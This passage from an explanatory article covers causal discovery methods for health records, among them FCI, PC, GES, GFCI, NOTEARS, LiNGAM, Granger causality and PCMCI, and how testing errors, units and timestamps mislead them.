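| X ↔ Y | Neither causes the other, and a hidden variable affects both |
| X o→ Y | Y doesn't cause X; either X causes Y, or a hidden variable affects both, or both are true |
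| X o–o Y | Either may cause the other, a hidden variable may affect both, or there may be a combination |

Unlike an arrow in a CPDAG, an arrow in a PAG therefore need not represent a direct effect, and in general it doesn't rule out a hidden common cause as well.

For the original four variables, without the hidden inflammation, FCI outputs D o→ K ←o H and K → A. The arrowheads at K come from the collider, as before. The circles are there because a hidden variable, perhaps a gene, could explain the link between diabetes and kidney disease without either causing the other, and the same is true of hypertension and kidney disease.

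K → A keeps its full arrow because the tests exclude every alternative. If anaemia caused kidney disease, or if a hidden variable were the only link between them, kidney disease would be a collider between diabetes and anaemia, and those two would be independent overall, but they are dependent. The tests also rule out a hidden variable that affects both kidney disease and anaemia while kidney disease causes anaemia, because diabetes and anaemia would then still be dependent given kidney disease, as with inflammation. Bystrova (2026), in *Causal discovery*, a lecture for the French medical research institute Inserm, calls this arrangement a Y-structure, after its shape: two unrelated causes, their common effect, and one further effect.

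So FCI establishes that kidney disease causes anaemia but not that diabetes causes kidney disease, even though doctors are confident of both. This is because the data include two possible causes of kidney disease but none of diabetes. If the data lacked hypertension, FCI's output would be D o–o K o–o A, which doesn't determine the direction of either link. Spirtes and colleagues give a similar example, in which FCI can infer from an imaginary dataset that smoking damages the lungs only because the data also record income and parents' smoking. They conclude that researchers who want to know whether one variable causes another should measure possible causes of the first, as well as the steps in between.

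Spirtes and colleagues proved that FCI's marks are correct if its assumptions hold and every test gives the right answer. They didn't know whether FCI found every mark that the independences determine. *A Characterization of Markov Equivalence Classes for Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2012) showed that FCI found all the arrowheads but not all the tails, and added rules that find the missing tails.

### Choosing a test and a threshold

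These proofs assume that we know whether two variables are independent. In practice, a program has to infer this from a sample, using a statistical test that the researcher chooses.

For measurements such as blood pressure, the usual choice is Fisher's z-test. It uses the partial correlation $\hat\rho$, the correlation that remains between two variables after removing what the conditioning variables explain linearly. With $N$ patients and $q$ conditioning variables, the test statistic is

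$$z=\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{N-q-3}\;\ln\frac{1+\hat\rho}{1-\hat\rho}$$

At the common significance level of 0.05, the program treats the variables as dependent if $z$ is above 1.96 or below −1.96. Fisher's test checks only for straight-line relationships. For example, if very low and very high potassium both raise the risk of death, the correlation between potassium and death could be near zero despite a strong dependence.

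For categories such as diagnoses, a common choice is the $G^2$ test, which compares the number of patients in each combination of categories with the number expected under independence. It doesn't assume that relationships are linear, but it needs many more patients. Conditioning on ten yes-or-no variables divides the patients into 1,024 groups, each with four combinations of the two variables being tested. When the sample has an average of fewer than ten patients per combination, Spirtes and colleagues skip the test and assume dependence. Under this rule, 10,000 patients are enough to condition on seven yes-or-no variables but not eight.

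PC and FCI treat any non-significant result as evidence of independence and delete the edge, whereas a clinical trial that finds no significant effect hasn't shown that there is none. With 500 patients and one conditioning variable, a partial correlation of 0.05 gives a $z$ of 1.1, and the algorithms delete the edge. With 50,000 patients, the same correlation gives a $z$ of 11.2, and the edge stays. A lower significance level removes more edges, including real ones, while a higher level keeps more false ones. Spirtes and colleagues warn that the level doesn't give the error rate of the finished graph, because that rate depends on which tests the algorithm runs, which depends on the unknown graph.

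### How one wrong test spreads

In the invented population, diabetes raises the rate of anaemia only from 12.7% to 18.4%. A study of 400 people would miss this difference about three times in four at the 0.05 level. When it does, PC deletes the edge between D and A in the first round and stores an empty separating set. The skeleton is still correct, because that edge doesn't belong in the graph. But since K is not in the separating set for D and A, PC treats K as a collider and draws D → K ← A, which shows anaemia causing kidney disease.

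The association between hypertension and anaemia is weaker still, and missing it has the same effect. So PC would usually get this arrow backwards with 400 people and right with 10,000. Readers couldn't tell from the output that the arrow was wrong, because the graph of three arrows pointing into K looks just as definite as the true one.

An error on one edge can also cause errors on others. PC conditions only on the current neighbours of a pair, so after wrongly deleting one edge, it may no longer condition on the variable that separates another pair, and a false edge then stays between them. Spirtes and colleagues report that in practice PC finds edges much more reliably than their directions.

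*Assessing directional connections between symptoms, cognition, insight, and real-life functioning in schizophrenia* (Brasso, Colli and colleagues, 2026) shows a similar gap in clinical data. The researchers applied a variant of FCI to data from 215 patients and repeated the analysis on 1,000 subsamples, each containing 90% of the patients. An edge between avolition (lack of motivation) and expressive deficits appeared in 95% of the subsamples. The published graph's arrow from avolition to expressive deficits appeared in only 43%, and in another 28% the edge had circles at both ends. Because the subsamples shared most of their patients, these figures probably understate how much the directions would vary between independent studies.

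Several later versions of PC are designed to reduce these errors. Conservative PC checks every set of neighbours that separates the outer two variables, and marks a collider only if none of the sets contains the middle one. In the study of 400 people, both the empty set and {K} would appear to separate diabetes from anaemia. Only one of these sets contains K, so conservative PC would mark the case as ambiguous instead of drawing the false arrow. But it removes edges in much the same way as PC, and *Causal Discovery with False Positive Error Control* (2026) gives an example in which both algorithms make errors after deleting edges too early.

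Colombo and Maathuis (2014) pointed out in *Order-Independent Constraint-Based Causal Structure Learning* that PC's output can depend on the order of the columns in the data file. The order affects which edges PC deletes first, and so which tests it runs later. Their version, PC-Stable, updates the lists of neighbours only at the end of each round. Kitson and colleagues report that in simulations with 1,000 variables and 50 rows of data, PC-Stable's graphs were closer to the truth than PC's and varied much less when the columns were reordered. With 50 variables and 1,000 rows, the two methods performed about equally well.

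FCI is more vulnerable to testing errors because it runs more tests, and a single finding of independence is enough to delete an edge. *Efficient Latent Variable Causal Discovery* (2025) calls this the repeated testing problem. If each test had a 2% chance of missing a real dependence, and the tests were independent, a real edge tested 50 times would have a 64% chance of being deleted. Tests on the same patients are correlated, so the actual risk would be lower, but it still grows with the number of tests.

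Background knowledge can reduce the number of tests and supply edge directions that the data can't determine, but it has to be correct. *From Guess2Graph* (2025) shows that one wrong constraint can make PC keep false edges between other variables, even with perfect tests and unlimited data.

### How the cost grows

An exhaustive search would test every pair of variables given every possible set of the others. For $n$ variables that takes up to $n(n-1)\,2^{n-3}$ tests, or about 50 million for 20 variables. PC saves most of this work by conditioning only on neighbours. If no variable in the true graph has more than $k$ neighbours, Spirtes and colleagues give the upper limit as

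$$2\binom{n}{2}\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n-1}{i}$$

For 20 variables, the limit is about 441,000 tests if $k$ is 3 and 16.6 million if $k$ is 6. The average number of tests is much lower, but it still rises steeply with the number of neighbours. PC therefore suits sparse graphs, in which each variable has few direct causes and effects.

Computing time is no longer the main obstacle for such graphs. Kitson and colleagues cite a 2016 test in which a variant called PC-MAX handled 20,000 simulated variables on a powerful laptop in under five minutes. FCI is slower because of its extra search. Really Fast Causal Inference, a version that skips this search, ran about 250 times faster on some simulated graphs with 500 variables, but it can keep edges that FCI would remove.

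Researchers can also save time by limiting how many variables PC conditions on at once, but PC then cannot remove some false edges. *CasualSynth* (2026) ran PC with a limit of four on data from ALARM, a simulated patient-monitoring network with a known graph. PC made 12 edge errors with 1,000 records and still made nine with 10,000. The study attributes the remaining errors partly to outcomes with more than four direct causes, and partly to ventilation variables that almost completely determine one another.

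## How do score-based methods choose a causal graph?

Score-based methods give each candidate graph a score that rewards fit to the data and penalises complexity, then search for the graph with the highest score. PC and FCI instead decide on each edge through separate tests, so one wrong result can cause errors in later steps. Score-based methods avoid some of PC's errors in small samples, but the standard scores are the same for all graphs in a Markov equivalence class. In very large datasets, even a weak association due to a hidden common cause is enough to add an edge.

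### When an edge is worth its penalty

The most common score is the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC. For a graph $G$ and $n$ patients it is

$$\text{BIC}(G)=\log \hat L-\frac{k}{2}\log n$$

Here $\hat L$ is the probability that the model assigns to the observed data when its $k$ parameters have their best-fitting values, and log is the natural logarithm. An extra edge never lowers the log-likelihood, $\log\hat L$, because the model could give that edge a weight of zero. Without the penalty, a graph with every possible edge would therefore score at least as well as any other.

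For a linear model with normally distributed noise (a linear-Gaussian model), we can work out exactly when an edge raises the score. Suppose $y$ already has some parents (direct causes in the graph) and we consider adding $x$ as another. Let $\hat\rho$ be the partial correlation between $x$ and $y$ given the existing parents. The new edge shrinks the unexplained variance of $y$ by a factor of $1-\hat\rho^2$, which raises the log-likelihood by $-\frac{n}{2}\log(1-\hat\rho^2)$. It also adds one parameter, which costs $\frac12\log n$. The score therefore rises when

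$$-n\log(1-\hat\rho^2)>\log n,\qquad\text{or roughly}\qquad \hat\rho^2>\frac{\log n}{n}$$

| Patients | Smallest partial correlation that adds an edge | Equivalent significance level |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.11 | 0.013 |
| 10,000 | 0.030 | 0.002 |
| 400,000 | 0.006 | 0.0003 |

The last column shows that BIC amounts to an independence test that becomes stricter as the data grow. *High-dimensional consistency in score-based and hybrid structure learning* (2015) likewise says that PC and the main score-based algorithm use the same basic principle on Gaussian data. Although the test becomes stricter, the smallest correlation that adds an edge falls towards zero, because larger samples give more precise estimates of correlations.

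As the number of patients grows, BIC becomes more likely to add a false edge between two variables whose common cause is missing from the data. Suppose an unrecorded variable, such as frailty, has a correlation of 0.1 with each of two laboratory values that are otherwise unrelated. The two values then have a correlation of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. With 10,000 patients, BIC would add an edge between them only about 2% of the time. With 400,000, about the number in Delphi-2M's training data, it would almost always add one. The change happens at around 117,000 patients, although the patients' biology is the same.

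*How Does Bayesian Causal Discovery Fail?* (2026) derives the same kind of threshold for a related Bayesian score and confirms that the score adds an edge between two variables once their dependence exceeds the threshold, even if the dependence is due entirely to confounding. PC has this problem too, since its usual test at the 0.05 level detects even weaker correlations.

Researchers can multiply the penalty by a constant. A factor of 4 doubles the smallest correlation that adds an edge, so the false edge in this example would not appear until there were about 530,000 patients. But the larger penalty would also remove edges for real effects of the same strength, because a real effect and a confounded correlation of equal strength change the score equally. Very large datasets therefore tend to produce dense graphs, in which an edge is little evidence that the link is strong enough to matter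 clinically.

### Equivalent graphs get equal scores

BIC can't determine the direction of a single edge. A model in which diabetes (D) causes kidney disease (K) multiplies the probability of diabetes by the probability of kidney disease given diabetes. The reverse model starts with kidney disease. Both products equal the same joint probability:

$$P(D)\,P(K\mid D)=P(D,K)=P(K)\,P(D\mid K)$$

The two models therefore fit any dataset equally well. Each has three parameters, so they also have the same penalty.

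The same holds for larger equivalence classes. If A is anaemia, the chain D → K → A, its reverse and the fork D ← K → A can all be written as $P(D,K)\,P(K,A)/P(K)$, with five parameters each. A collider such as D → K ← H, where H is hypertension, has a different formula, $P(D)\,P(H)\,P(K\mid D,H)$, and six parameters, so its score can differ. Score-based search therefore gets its directions from colliders, as PC does. *Learning Equivalence Classes of Bayesian-Network Structures* (Chickering, 2002) lists several other common scores that give equivalent graphs the same score, including AIC and BDe. Researchers can add directions from outside the data, and *Score-Based Causal Discovery with Temporal Background Information* (2025) adapts the search to a known order in time.

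### Greedy equivalence search

Scoring every possible graph is infeasible. Twenty variables allow 2.3 × 10<sup>72</sup> directed acyclic graphs, according to *Identifiability of Gaussian structural equation models with equal error variances* (2012). Greedy equivalence search (GES) instead makes one change at a time, always choosing the change that raises the score most.

GES moves between equivalence classes, not individual graphs. It starts with no edges. In the forward phase, it tries every edge it could add to any graph in the current class, then moves to the class that contains the highest-scoring result. When no addition raises the score, the backward phase removes edges in the same way until no removal raises it.

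We can follow these steps in the invented population from the PC example, where diabetes and hypertension both cause kidney disease, which causes anaemia. If 10,000 records match the population's proportions exactly, the forward phase runs as follows:

| Step | Best addition | Gain in log-likelihood | Penalty | Change in BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | K–A | 324.3 | 4.6 | +319.7 |
| 2 | D–K | 219.5 | 4.6 | +214.9 |
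| 3 | H–K, forming D → K ← H | 161.8 | 9.2 | +152.6 |
| 4 | D–H | 0 | 4.6 | −4.6 (stop) |

No edge has a direction after the first two steps, because the class contains both chains and the fork. At step 3, GES could raise the score by 146.8 by adding the edge without making K a collider. Making K a collider takes one more parameter but fits better, because only this option leaves diabetes and hypertension independent. It also fixes the arrow K → A, since the graph has no collider between D and A. The backward phase removes nothing, and GES returns the true graph.

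The example also shows why GES searches over classes instead of single graphs. At step 2, a program that stored only one graph might have drawn K → D, which has the same score as D → K. It could not then have reached D → K ← H by adding a single edge. Chickering describes this dependence on arbitrary choices as a reason to search over classes.

With 400 patients in the same proportions, the version without a collider would score higher at step 3 (+3.1 against +0.5), and GES would return three edges with no arrows. This result is also wrong, because the equivalence class it represents excludes the true graph. But it doesn't show anaemia causing kidney disease, whereas PC's output usually would in a study of this size. The version with the collider starts to score higher at about 4,000 patients.

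### The guarantee and its limits

GES can find the best graph even though it looks only one step ahead. Chickering (2002), in *Optimal Structure Identification With Greedy Search*, proved that with enough data, GES finds the true equivalence class if the independences in the data are exactly those of some DAG over the measured variables. This condition requires causal faithfulness and no hidden common causes that would change the pattern of independences.

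The proof relies on local consistency, which means that in large samples, adding an edge raises the score if the edge captures a dependence that the graph lacks, and lowers it otherwise. The forward phase can therefore stop only when the graph accounts for every dependence, though the graph may have too many edges by then. Chickering proved that single steps always lead from such a graph towards the true class, so the backward phase can't stop before reaching it.

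With a finite sample, greedy equivalence search (GES) can miss the highest-scoring graph. In *Extremely Greedy Equivalence Search*, Nazaret and Blei (2025) ran GES on simulated data with 10,000 records and up to 100 variables. It often returned too many edges, especially when the true graph was dense. The true graph consistently scored higher than the one GES returned, so the errors came from the search rather than the score. Their version, XGES, removes edges as soon as doing so improves the score, while GES waits for a second phase. XGES was more accurate than GES in all their simulations and about ten times as fast.

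An earlier version, Fast GES (FGES), was designed for speed. It stores partial scores for reuse and divides the work among processors. *A million variables and more* (Ramsey, Glymour and colleagues, 2016) applied it to a simulated dataset with a million variables and 1,000 records. The run took 11 hours on 120 processors. About 94% of the edges FGES drew were real, and it found about 95% of the real edges. It also got 83% of its arrowheads right.

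Those data were unusually easy, with strong linear effects, few edges per variable and no hidden causes. FGES did worse on variables with three categories, which are closer to the diagnosis codes in a health record. With 1,000 such variables and 1,000 edges, it found 75% of the edges and 44% of the arrowheads. Nazaret and Blei report that FGES doesn't reproduce GES's search exactly and is less accurate as a result.

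### GFCI and hidden common causes

Ramsey and colleagues warn that GES "will systematically introduce extra edges" when common causes are missing from the data. For example, if smoking causes both lung disease and gum disease but nobody recorded who smoked, the two diseases will be associated and GES will add an edge between them.

If GES draws this edge as lung disease → gum disease, the graph implies that asbestos and gum disease are independent among people with the same lung status. They are actually dependent, because lung disease is a collider between asbestos and smoking, so GES has to add a false edge from asbestos to gum disease, much as PC did when inflammation was unrecorded. If GES draws the arrow the other way, it has to add a false edge from tooth-brushing to lung disease.

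Chickering and Meek (2013), in *Finding Optimal Bayesian Networks*, tested GES on simulated data with this structure. They proved that, given enough data, GES ends with a graph that can represent the distribution and has no unnecessary parts, even when there are hidden variables. But two classes of graphs met that description, and both had a false edge. GES ended with the simpler class in about three-quarters of the runs that reached either, whether it had a few records or hundreds of thousands.

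Greedy Fast Causal Inference (GFCI) corrects such graphs by combining the two approaches:

1. It runs FGES as if there were no hidden common causes.
2. It tests the remaining edges for independence, as FCI does, and removes those that fail. Here it finds that asbestos and gum disease are independent overall and deletes the edge between them.
3. It erases the directions and works them out again, using colliders from FGES and from its own tests, along with FCI's rules.

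The output is a partial ancestral graph: asbestos o→ lung disease ↔ gum disease ←o poor brushing. The double-headed arrow correctly shows that lung disease and gum disease share an unrecorded cause, smoking.

GFCI seems considerably more accurate than FCI-type methods that rely on tests alone. *The Greedy Fast Causal Inference (GFCI) Algorithm for Continuous Variables* (2016), an overview from the Center for Causal Discovery, reports simulations with 1,000 variables, 1,000 edges and 2,000 records. When 50 variables were hidden, 98% of GFCI's arrowheads were correct, compared with 40% for Really Fast Causal Inference. But GFCI found only 33% of the double-headed arrows, and only 14% when 200 variables were hidden. A graph with few double-headed arrows is therefore poor evidence of few hidden common causes.

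The overview also assumes that no values are missing and that patients were selected independently of the measured variables. However, the *GFCI* chapter of the Tetrad manual describes the algorithm's output as sound under selection bias. GFCI still tests many sets of neighbours for each edge, so the repeated testing problem remains. *Efficient Latent Variable Causal Discovery* proposes variants that replace FGES with newer score-based searches.

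### NOTEARS and the units of measurement

GES and GFCI leave many edges without a direction. Other methods return a single graph with every edge directed, but they need stronger assumptions.

*DAGs with NO TEARS* (2018) introduced NOTEARS, which replaces step-by-step search with the kind of continuous optimisation that trains neural networks. It stores the graph as a $d\times d$ table of weights, $W$, in which $W_{ij}$ is the linear effect of variable $i$ on variable $j$. It looks for the weights that predict each variable from its parents with the smallest squared error, subject to

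$$h(W)=\mathrm{tr}\big(e^{W\circ W}\big)-d=0$$

The symbol $\circ$ multiplies the table by itself entry by entry, which squares each weight so that none is negative. The matrix exponential adds up the powers of the squared table. In the $m$-th power, the diagonal entries are non-zero only if the graph has a route of $m$ arrows that leads back to its start. The trace, tr, sums the diagonal, and subtracting $d$ removes the trace of an empty graph. So $h$ is zero exactly when the graph has no cycles. For two variables with weights of 0.5 in one direction and 0.2 in the other, $h$ is about 0.01, and it would be zero if either weight were zero.

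NOTEARS starts with a mild penalty on $h$ and increases it until $h$ is almost zero, then deletes the smallest weights. The method is popular because it can use standard optimisation software, and later versions extend it to neural networks. However, the problem has many local optima, and Nazaret and Blei note that such methods are not guaranteed to find the true graph.

NOTEARS recovered simulated graphs remarkably well, but Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, found a likely explanation that has little to do with causation. For two variables, the total squared error of the model X → Y is

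$$\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X)$$

The squared error of X → Y is smaller than that of Y → X exactly when X has the smaller variance. A method that minimises squared error therefore draws the arrow from the variable with lower variance to the one with higher variance.

Variance depends on units. If creatinine has a standard deviation of 0.5 mg/dL and haemoglobin has one of 2 g/dL, the arrow would run from creatinine to haemoglobin. European laboratories often report creatinine in µmol/L, which multiplies the values by 88.4 and raises the standard deviation to about 44 µmol/L. The arrow would then run from haemoglobin to creatinine, even though the patients are the same.

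In simulations, variance usually increases from cause to effect, because each variable inherits variation from its causes and adds its own noise. Reisach and colleagues measured how often variance increased along causal paths, where a score of 0.5 would mean that variance held no information about direction. Common simulation designs averaged above 0.94, while a real dataset of protein signals scored 0.57. A deliberately simple method they wrote, which sorts the variables by variance and predicts each one from those before it, did about as well as NOTEARS in simulations. After they rescaled every variable to the same variance, NOTEARS recovered neither the true graph nor its equivalence class.

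Squared error can be a legitimate guide to causal direction in one case, when every variable has the same noise variance. *Identifiability of Gaussian structural equation models with equal error variances* shows that the direction can then be recovered even from Gaussian data. But creatinine, heart rate and age are measured in unrelated units, so there is no reason to expect equal noise variances in a health record.

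Later work has answered this criticism only in part. *Better Simulations for Validating Causal Discovery* (2024) accepts that NOTEARS depends on units and offers a new way to generate test data, which makes comparisons between methods fairer but doesn't change NOTEARS. Rescaling the data doesn't fully fix benchmarks either, since Reisach and colleagues showed that correlations in rescaled simulations can still reveal the direction of a chain. *Concomitant DAG Learning* (2026) describes newer versions of $h$, one of which takes less computation. Replacing $h$ alone would not remove the dependence on units, because that dependence comes from the squared error.

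### LiNGAM and the shape of the noise

LiNGAM, short for linear non-Gaussian acyclic model, uses a more principled source of information, which is whether prediction errors are independent of the predictor. If Y is a weighted sum of X and independent noise, then predicting Y from X leaves errors that are independent of X. Predicting X from Y generally leaves errors that depend on Y, unless X and the noise are both Gaussian.

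Suppose a patient's dose of a drug is one unit above or below average, with equal probability. The blood level of the drug is the dose plus the effect of other influences, which are also +1 or −1 with equal probability and independent of the dose. There are four equally likely cases:

| Dose | Other influences | Blood level | Error predicting level from dose | Error predicting dose from level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
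| +1 | +1 | +2 | +1 | 0 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

The best linear prediction of the level is the dose. Its errors are +1 and −1 equally often at either dose, so they are independent of the dose. The best linear prediction of the dose is half the level. Its errors are zero when the level is +2 or −2 and either +1 or −1 when the level is 0, so they depend on the level even though they are uncorrelated with it. LiNGAM would therefore return the correct direction, from dose to level.

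If the dose and the other influences were both Gaussian, this difference would disappear. The errors would be uncorrelated with the predictor in both directions, and jointly Gaussian variables that are uncorrelated are also independent. If the noise is nearly Gaussian, the difference is slight and takes many patients to detect.

Reisach and colleagues list LiNGAM's other assumptions as linear effects, causal faithfulness and no hidden common causes. If there is a hidden common cause, both causal directions can be wrong. Suppose two laboratory values don't affect each other, but each is the sum of the same hidden variable and its own noise. The hidden variable and both noise terms are each +1 or −1 with equal probability. Whichever laboratory value is used to predict the other, the prediction errors depend on the predictor to the same degree, so a program that picks the direction with less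 dependence will pick one by chance.

A curved relationship can mislead LiNGAM in a similar way. *Scalable Causal Structure Learning* (Upadhyaya, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a review for biomedical researchers, describes LiNGAM as working very well on linear data but not on nonlinear data. Related methods allow curved effects and can then find the direction even with Gaussian noise, but they still require the noise to be independent of the cause. None of these models fits yes-or-no diagnoses well, because such diagnoses aren't sums of causes and noise.

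Changing units doesn't affect whether the errors are independent. The original LiNGAM algorithm was still sensitive to rescaling because of how it searched, but a later version, DirectLiNGAM, isn't sensitive to it.

### Six methods compared

All the methods below also assume the causal Markov condition and a graph without cycles.

| Method | Main further assumptions | Output | Hidden common causes |
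|---|---|---|---|
| PC | Causal faithfulness; a suitable independence test | CPDAG (one equivalence class) | Assumes none |
| FCI | Causal faithfulness; a suitable independence test | PAG | Allows them |
| GES and FGES | Causal faithfulness; a score that suits the data | CPDAG | Assume none; add false edges if there are any |
| GFCI | Causal faithfulness; a suitable score and test | PAG | Allows them, but often fails to mark them |
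| NOTEARS | Linear effects; measurement scales that reflect causal order, as with equal noise | One DAG with weights | Assumes none |
| LiNGAM | Causal faithfulness; linear effects; independent, non-Gaussian noise | One DAG with weights | Assumes none |

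## Does the order of events in a record reveal what caused what?

Most entries in a health record have a date, and an effect can't come before its cause, so dates can rule out some of the causal directions that PC and GES leave open. But one change can regularly come before another without causing it, and the recorded time is often not when the change happened in the patient's body. Methods designed for dated measurements can deal with the first problem if the data include the common causes of both changes. They can't correct misleading times, because they take the recorded times as given.

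### Granger causality

The oldest of these methods comes from the economist Clive Granger, who published it in 1969. A variable $X$ Granger-causes $Y$ if the past of $X$ improves the prediction of $Y$ beyond what the past of $Y$ already allows. Butler and colleagues write this as a reduction in the variance of the prediction error:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y_{t+1}\mid X_{\le t},Y_{\le t})<\mathrm{Var}(Y_{t+1}\mid Y_{\le t})$$

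The inequality must still hold when both sides also include the past of every other variable in the dataset. In the standard test, an analyst fits one linear forecasting model without the past of $X$ and another with it, then checks whether the second fits the data significantly better.

This is a claim about prediction. Suppose an unrecorded infection flares up at random from hour to hour. Each flare raises the patient's temperature one hour later and lowers their blood pressure three hours later, but temperature has no effect on blood pressure. On a suitable scale, the flares have a variance of 1, and each vital sign also has independent random variation with a variance of 0.25.

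A forecast of blood pressure from its own past has an error variance of 1.25, because earlier blood pressures reflect only earlier flares. Adding the temperature from two hours before reduces the error variance to 0.45, because that reading reflects the flare that is about to lower the blood pressure. Past blood pressure doesn't improve the forecast of temperature. So temperature Granger-causes blood pressure at a definite lag, but not the reverse, and more data would only make this result more certain. Yet in this example, a drug that brought down the fever would not prevent the fall in blood pressure, because the flare causes that fall.

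If the record included the infection, the error variance would be 0.25 with or without the temperature, and the link would disappear. Granger's condition about other variables doesn't remove the link when the infection is unrecorded, because it covers only measured variables.

A neural network trained to forecast this patient's blood pressure would learn to use the temperature from two hours earlier, and an explanation of the network would correctly show that it did. That lag is the same kind of evidence about cause as the Granger result. "Neural Granger causality" trains a network to forecast each variable, with a penalty that pushes the weights on unnecessary inputs to zero, and treats the remaining inputs as Granger causes. The network can capture curved relationships that a linear forecast would miss.

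For early warning, prediction may be enough. Butler and colleagues cite REACT, a system that uses Granger-style causation to predict acute kidney injury 16 hours earlier than the usual guideline-based pathway.

### PCMCI

Including more variables makes a hidden common cause less likely, but it also makes real links harder to detect. Runge, Nowack and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting causal associations in large nonlinear time series datasets*, demonstrated this with 468 months of climate data. We know from physics that sea temperatures in the tropical Pacific affect air temperatures in British Columbia, and not the reverse. Plain correlation suggested influence in both directions, but a Granger-style test that conditioned on the whole past of both series found only the correct link. When the researchers added an artificial variable driven by the Pacific temperatures, the test detected the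 link in only 53% of simulated versions. After they added six more variables unrelated to either temperature, it detected the link in 40%.

Their solution, PCMCI, conditions only on variables that seem relevant. It has two stages.

To select conditions for each variable, PCMCI lists every variable at every earlier time step, up to a maximum lag, as a possible cause. It removes those with no association, then tests the rest while conditioning on the strongest remaining candidate, then on the two strongest, and so on. The threshold for keeping a candidate is deliberately lenient, so the final list usually contains the real causes along with some false ones.

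**The momentary conditional independence (MCI) test.** PCMCI then tests each possible link again, using the lists from the first stage, written $\hat{\mathcal P}$. It keeps a link from variable $i$ to variable $j$ at lag $\tau$ only if the data reject this independence:

$$X^i_{t-\tau}\perp X^j_t\;\big|\;\hat{\mathcal P}(X^j_t)\setminus\{X^i_{t-\tau}\},\;\hat{\mathcal P}(X^i_{t-\tau})$$

For example, to test whether creatinine affects potassium six hours later, PCMCI conditions on the other likely causes of the current potassium, such as the previous potassium and a recent diuretic. It also conditions on the likely causes of the earlier creatinine, chiefly its own previous values. Both creatinine and potassium change slowly, so hourly readings nearly repeat each other. A hundred such readings hold much less information than a hundred independent ones, and two unrelated series can easily appear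 linked. Conditioning on creatinine's history reduces this problem by leaving only what was new in creatinine at that hour. In simulations, the ordinary PC algorithm reported some false links between slowly changing variables up to 25% of the time, against an intended rate of 5%. PCMCI kept close to the intended rate. In the climate example, it found the real link more than 80% of the time, even with all the extra variables.

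PCMCI assumes the causal Markov condition and causal faithfulness. It also assumes that the data include all common causes, that effects take at least one time step, and that the same links, with the same lags, hold throughout. Butler and colleagues note that in intensive care the causal structure may shift as a disease progresses. They add that most methods for time series are designed for one long set of measurements. Hospitals have short records from many patients, and an analyst who combines them must assume that the same causal graph applies to every patient.

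Runge and colleagues consider a missing link more trustworthy than a link that PCMCI finds, because an unmeasured cause can easily produce a false link but can completely hide a real one only by coincidence. That reasoning is weaker for treatments, because confounding by indication often acts in the opposite direction to a drug's effect and can nearly cancel it. For example, insulin lowers blood sugar, but doctors give it to patients whose blood sugar is high.

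### Same-time effects and hidden causes

A later version, PCMCI+, also tests for effects within a single time step. The order of events can't show the direction of these links, so PCMCI+ relies on patterns of independence, as PC does, and may leave the direction undecided. *Complex Dynamics in Psychological Data* (2025) applied it to time series of psychological symptoms. *Sensor data-driven analysis for identification of causal relationships* (2023) applied it to air pollution and breathing rate in people with asthma, using readings at intervals of 1 and 15 minutes and lags of up to eight hours.

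LPCMCI and tsFCI, an adaptation of FCI to time series, both allow for hidden common causes and return a partial ancestral graph. According to *A Survey on Causal Discovery Methods for I.I.D. and Time Series Data* (2023), tsFCI uses the order in time to direct edges and to limit which variables it conditions on. In the fever example, such a method could leave open whether temperature affects blood pressure or a hidden variable affects both. Butler and colleagues recommend such methods for intensive care, where they think the assumption of no hidden causes is least defensible. But these methods take much more computation, and they can't identify the hidden cause.

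DYNOTEARS extends NOTEARS to time series by fitting one table of same-time effects and another for each lag. Only the same-time table needs the constraint against cycles, because lagged effects always run forward in time. Like NOTEARS, it is sensitive to units of measurement.

### What temporal tiers settle

Many clinical datasets have only a rough order in time, but researchers can still use it as background knowledge by sorting the variables into tiers, such as characteristics at birth, conditions before admission, measurements on arrival, and outcomes after discharge. The algorithm then cannot draw an arrow from a later tier to an earlier one, though the tiers don't show that any of the permitted arrows exist. For example, sorting twenty variables into four tiers of five leaves only one possible direction for 150 of the 190 pairs. The other 40 pairs are within the same tier and could still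 go either way.

Telling FCI the order of one pair of events can also help it direct links between other pairs. In the earlier example of diabetes, kidney disease and anaemia, FCI could direct neither link without hypertension in the data. If we tell it that diabetes came before kidney disease, it returns diabetes o→ kidney disease → anaemia. The first link keeps a circle, but the second is now a full arrow, for the same reason as when hypertension was in the data.

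Because tiers constrain the direction of causal links, a wrong tier can make PC reverse cause and effect. If a late diagnosis puts diabetes after kidney disease in the record, tiers based on those dates would make PC show kidney disease causing diabetes.

### Record time and body time

A health record can easily show events in the wrong order, because its timestamps record when hospital staff did their work. A laboratory may timestamp a blood result when it reports it, an hour or more after a nurse drew the blood. Staff often assign diagnosis codes at discharge, for conditions that began before or during the stay. Doctors order tests when they are worried, so an abnormality may have begun before the first test that shows it.

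In the following invented case, a patient's stomach ulcer bleeds slowly overnight:

| Event | When it happened | Time in the record | Reason for the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ulcer starts to bleed | Monday 02:00 | Friday 15:00 | Staff code the diagnosis at discharge |
| Haemoglobin falls below normal | Monday 05:00 | Monday 09:20 | Nobody draws blood until 08:30, and the laboratory stamps the result when it reports it |
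| Blood pressure drops | Monday 08:00 | Monday 08:05 | The monitor takes a reading every few minutes |
| A transfusion starts | Monday 10:00 | Monday 10:00 | None |

The first three events happened in the order bleeding, haemoglobin, blood pressure. The record reverses this order and puts the transfusion four days before the bleeding that made it necessary. If an analyst built tiers from these times, the algorithm could not draw the two true arrows, from bleeding to haemoglobin and from bleeding to blood pressure.

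The late code can also produce a false causal link. Low blood pressure and low haemoglobin are associated here because the bleeding caused both. PCMCI conditions only on earlier entries, so it would not condition on Friday's code when testing the link between Monday's readings. Across many such patients, its output would tend to show low blood pressure leading to low haemoglobin.

Using the time of the blood draw, where the record has it, would help only a little. The draw, at 08:30, still comes after the drop in blood pressure that prompted it. Moving all the discharge codes to the start of the stay isn't safe either, since some of them describe complications that developed later. A cautious analyst would use only orderings that don't depend on when staff made an entry, such as age and sex before any illness and death after everything else.

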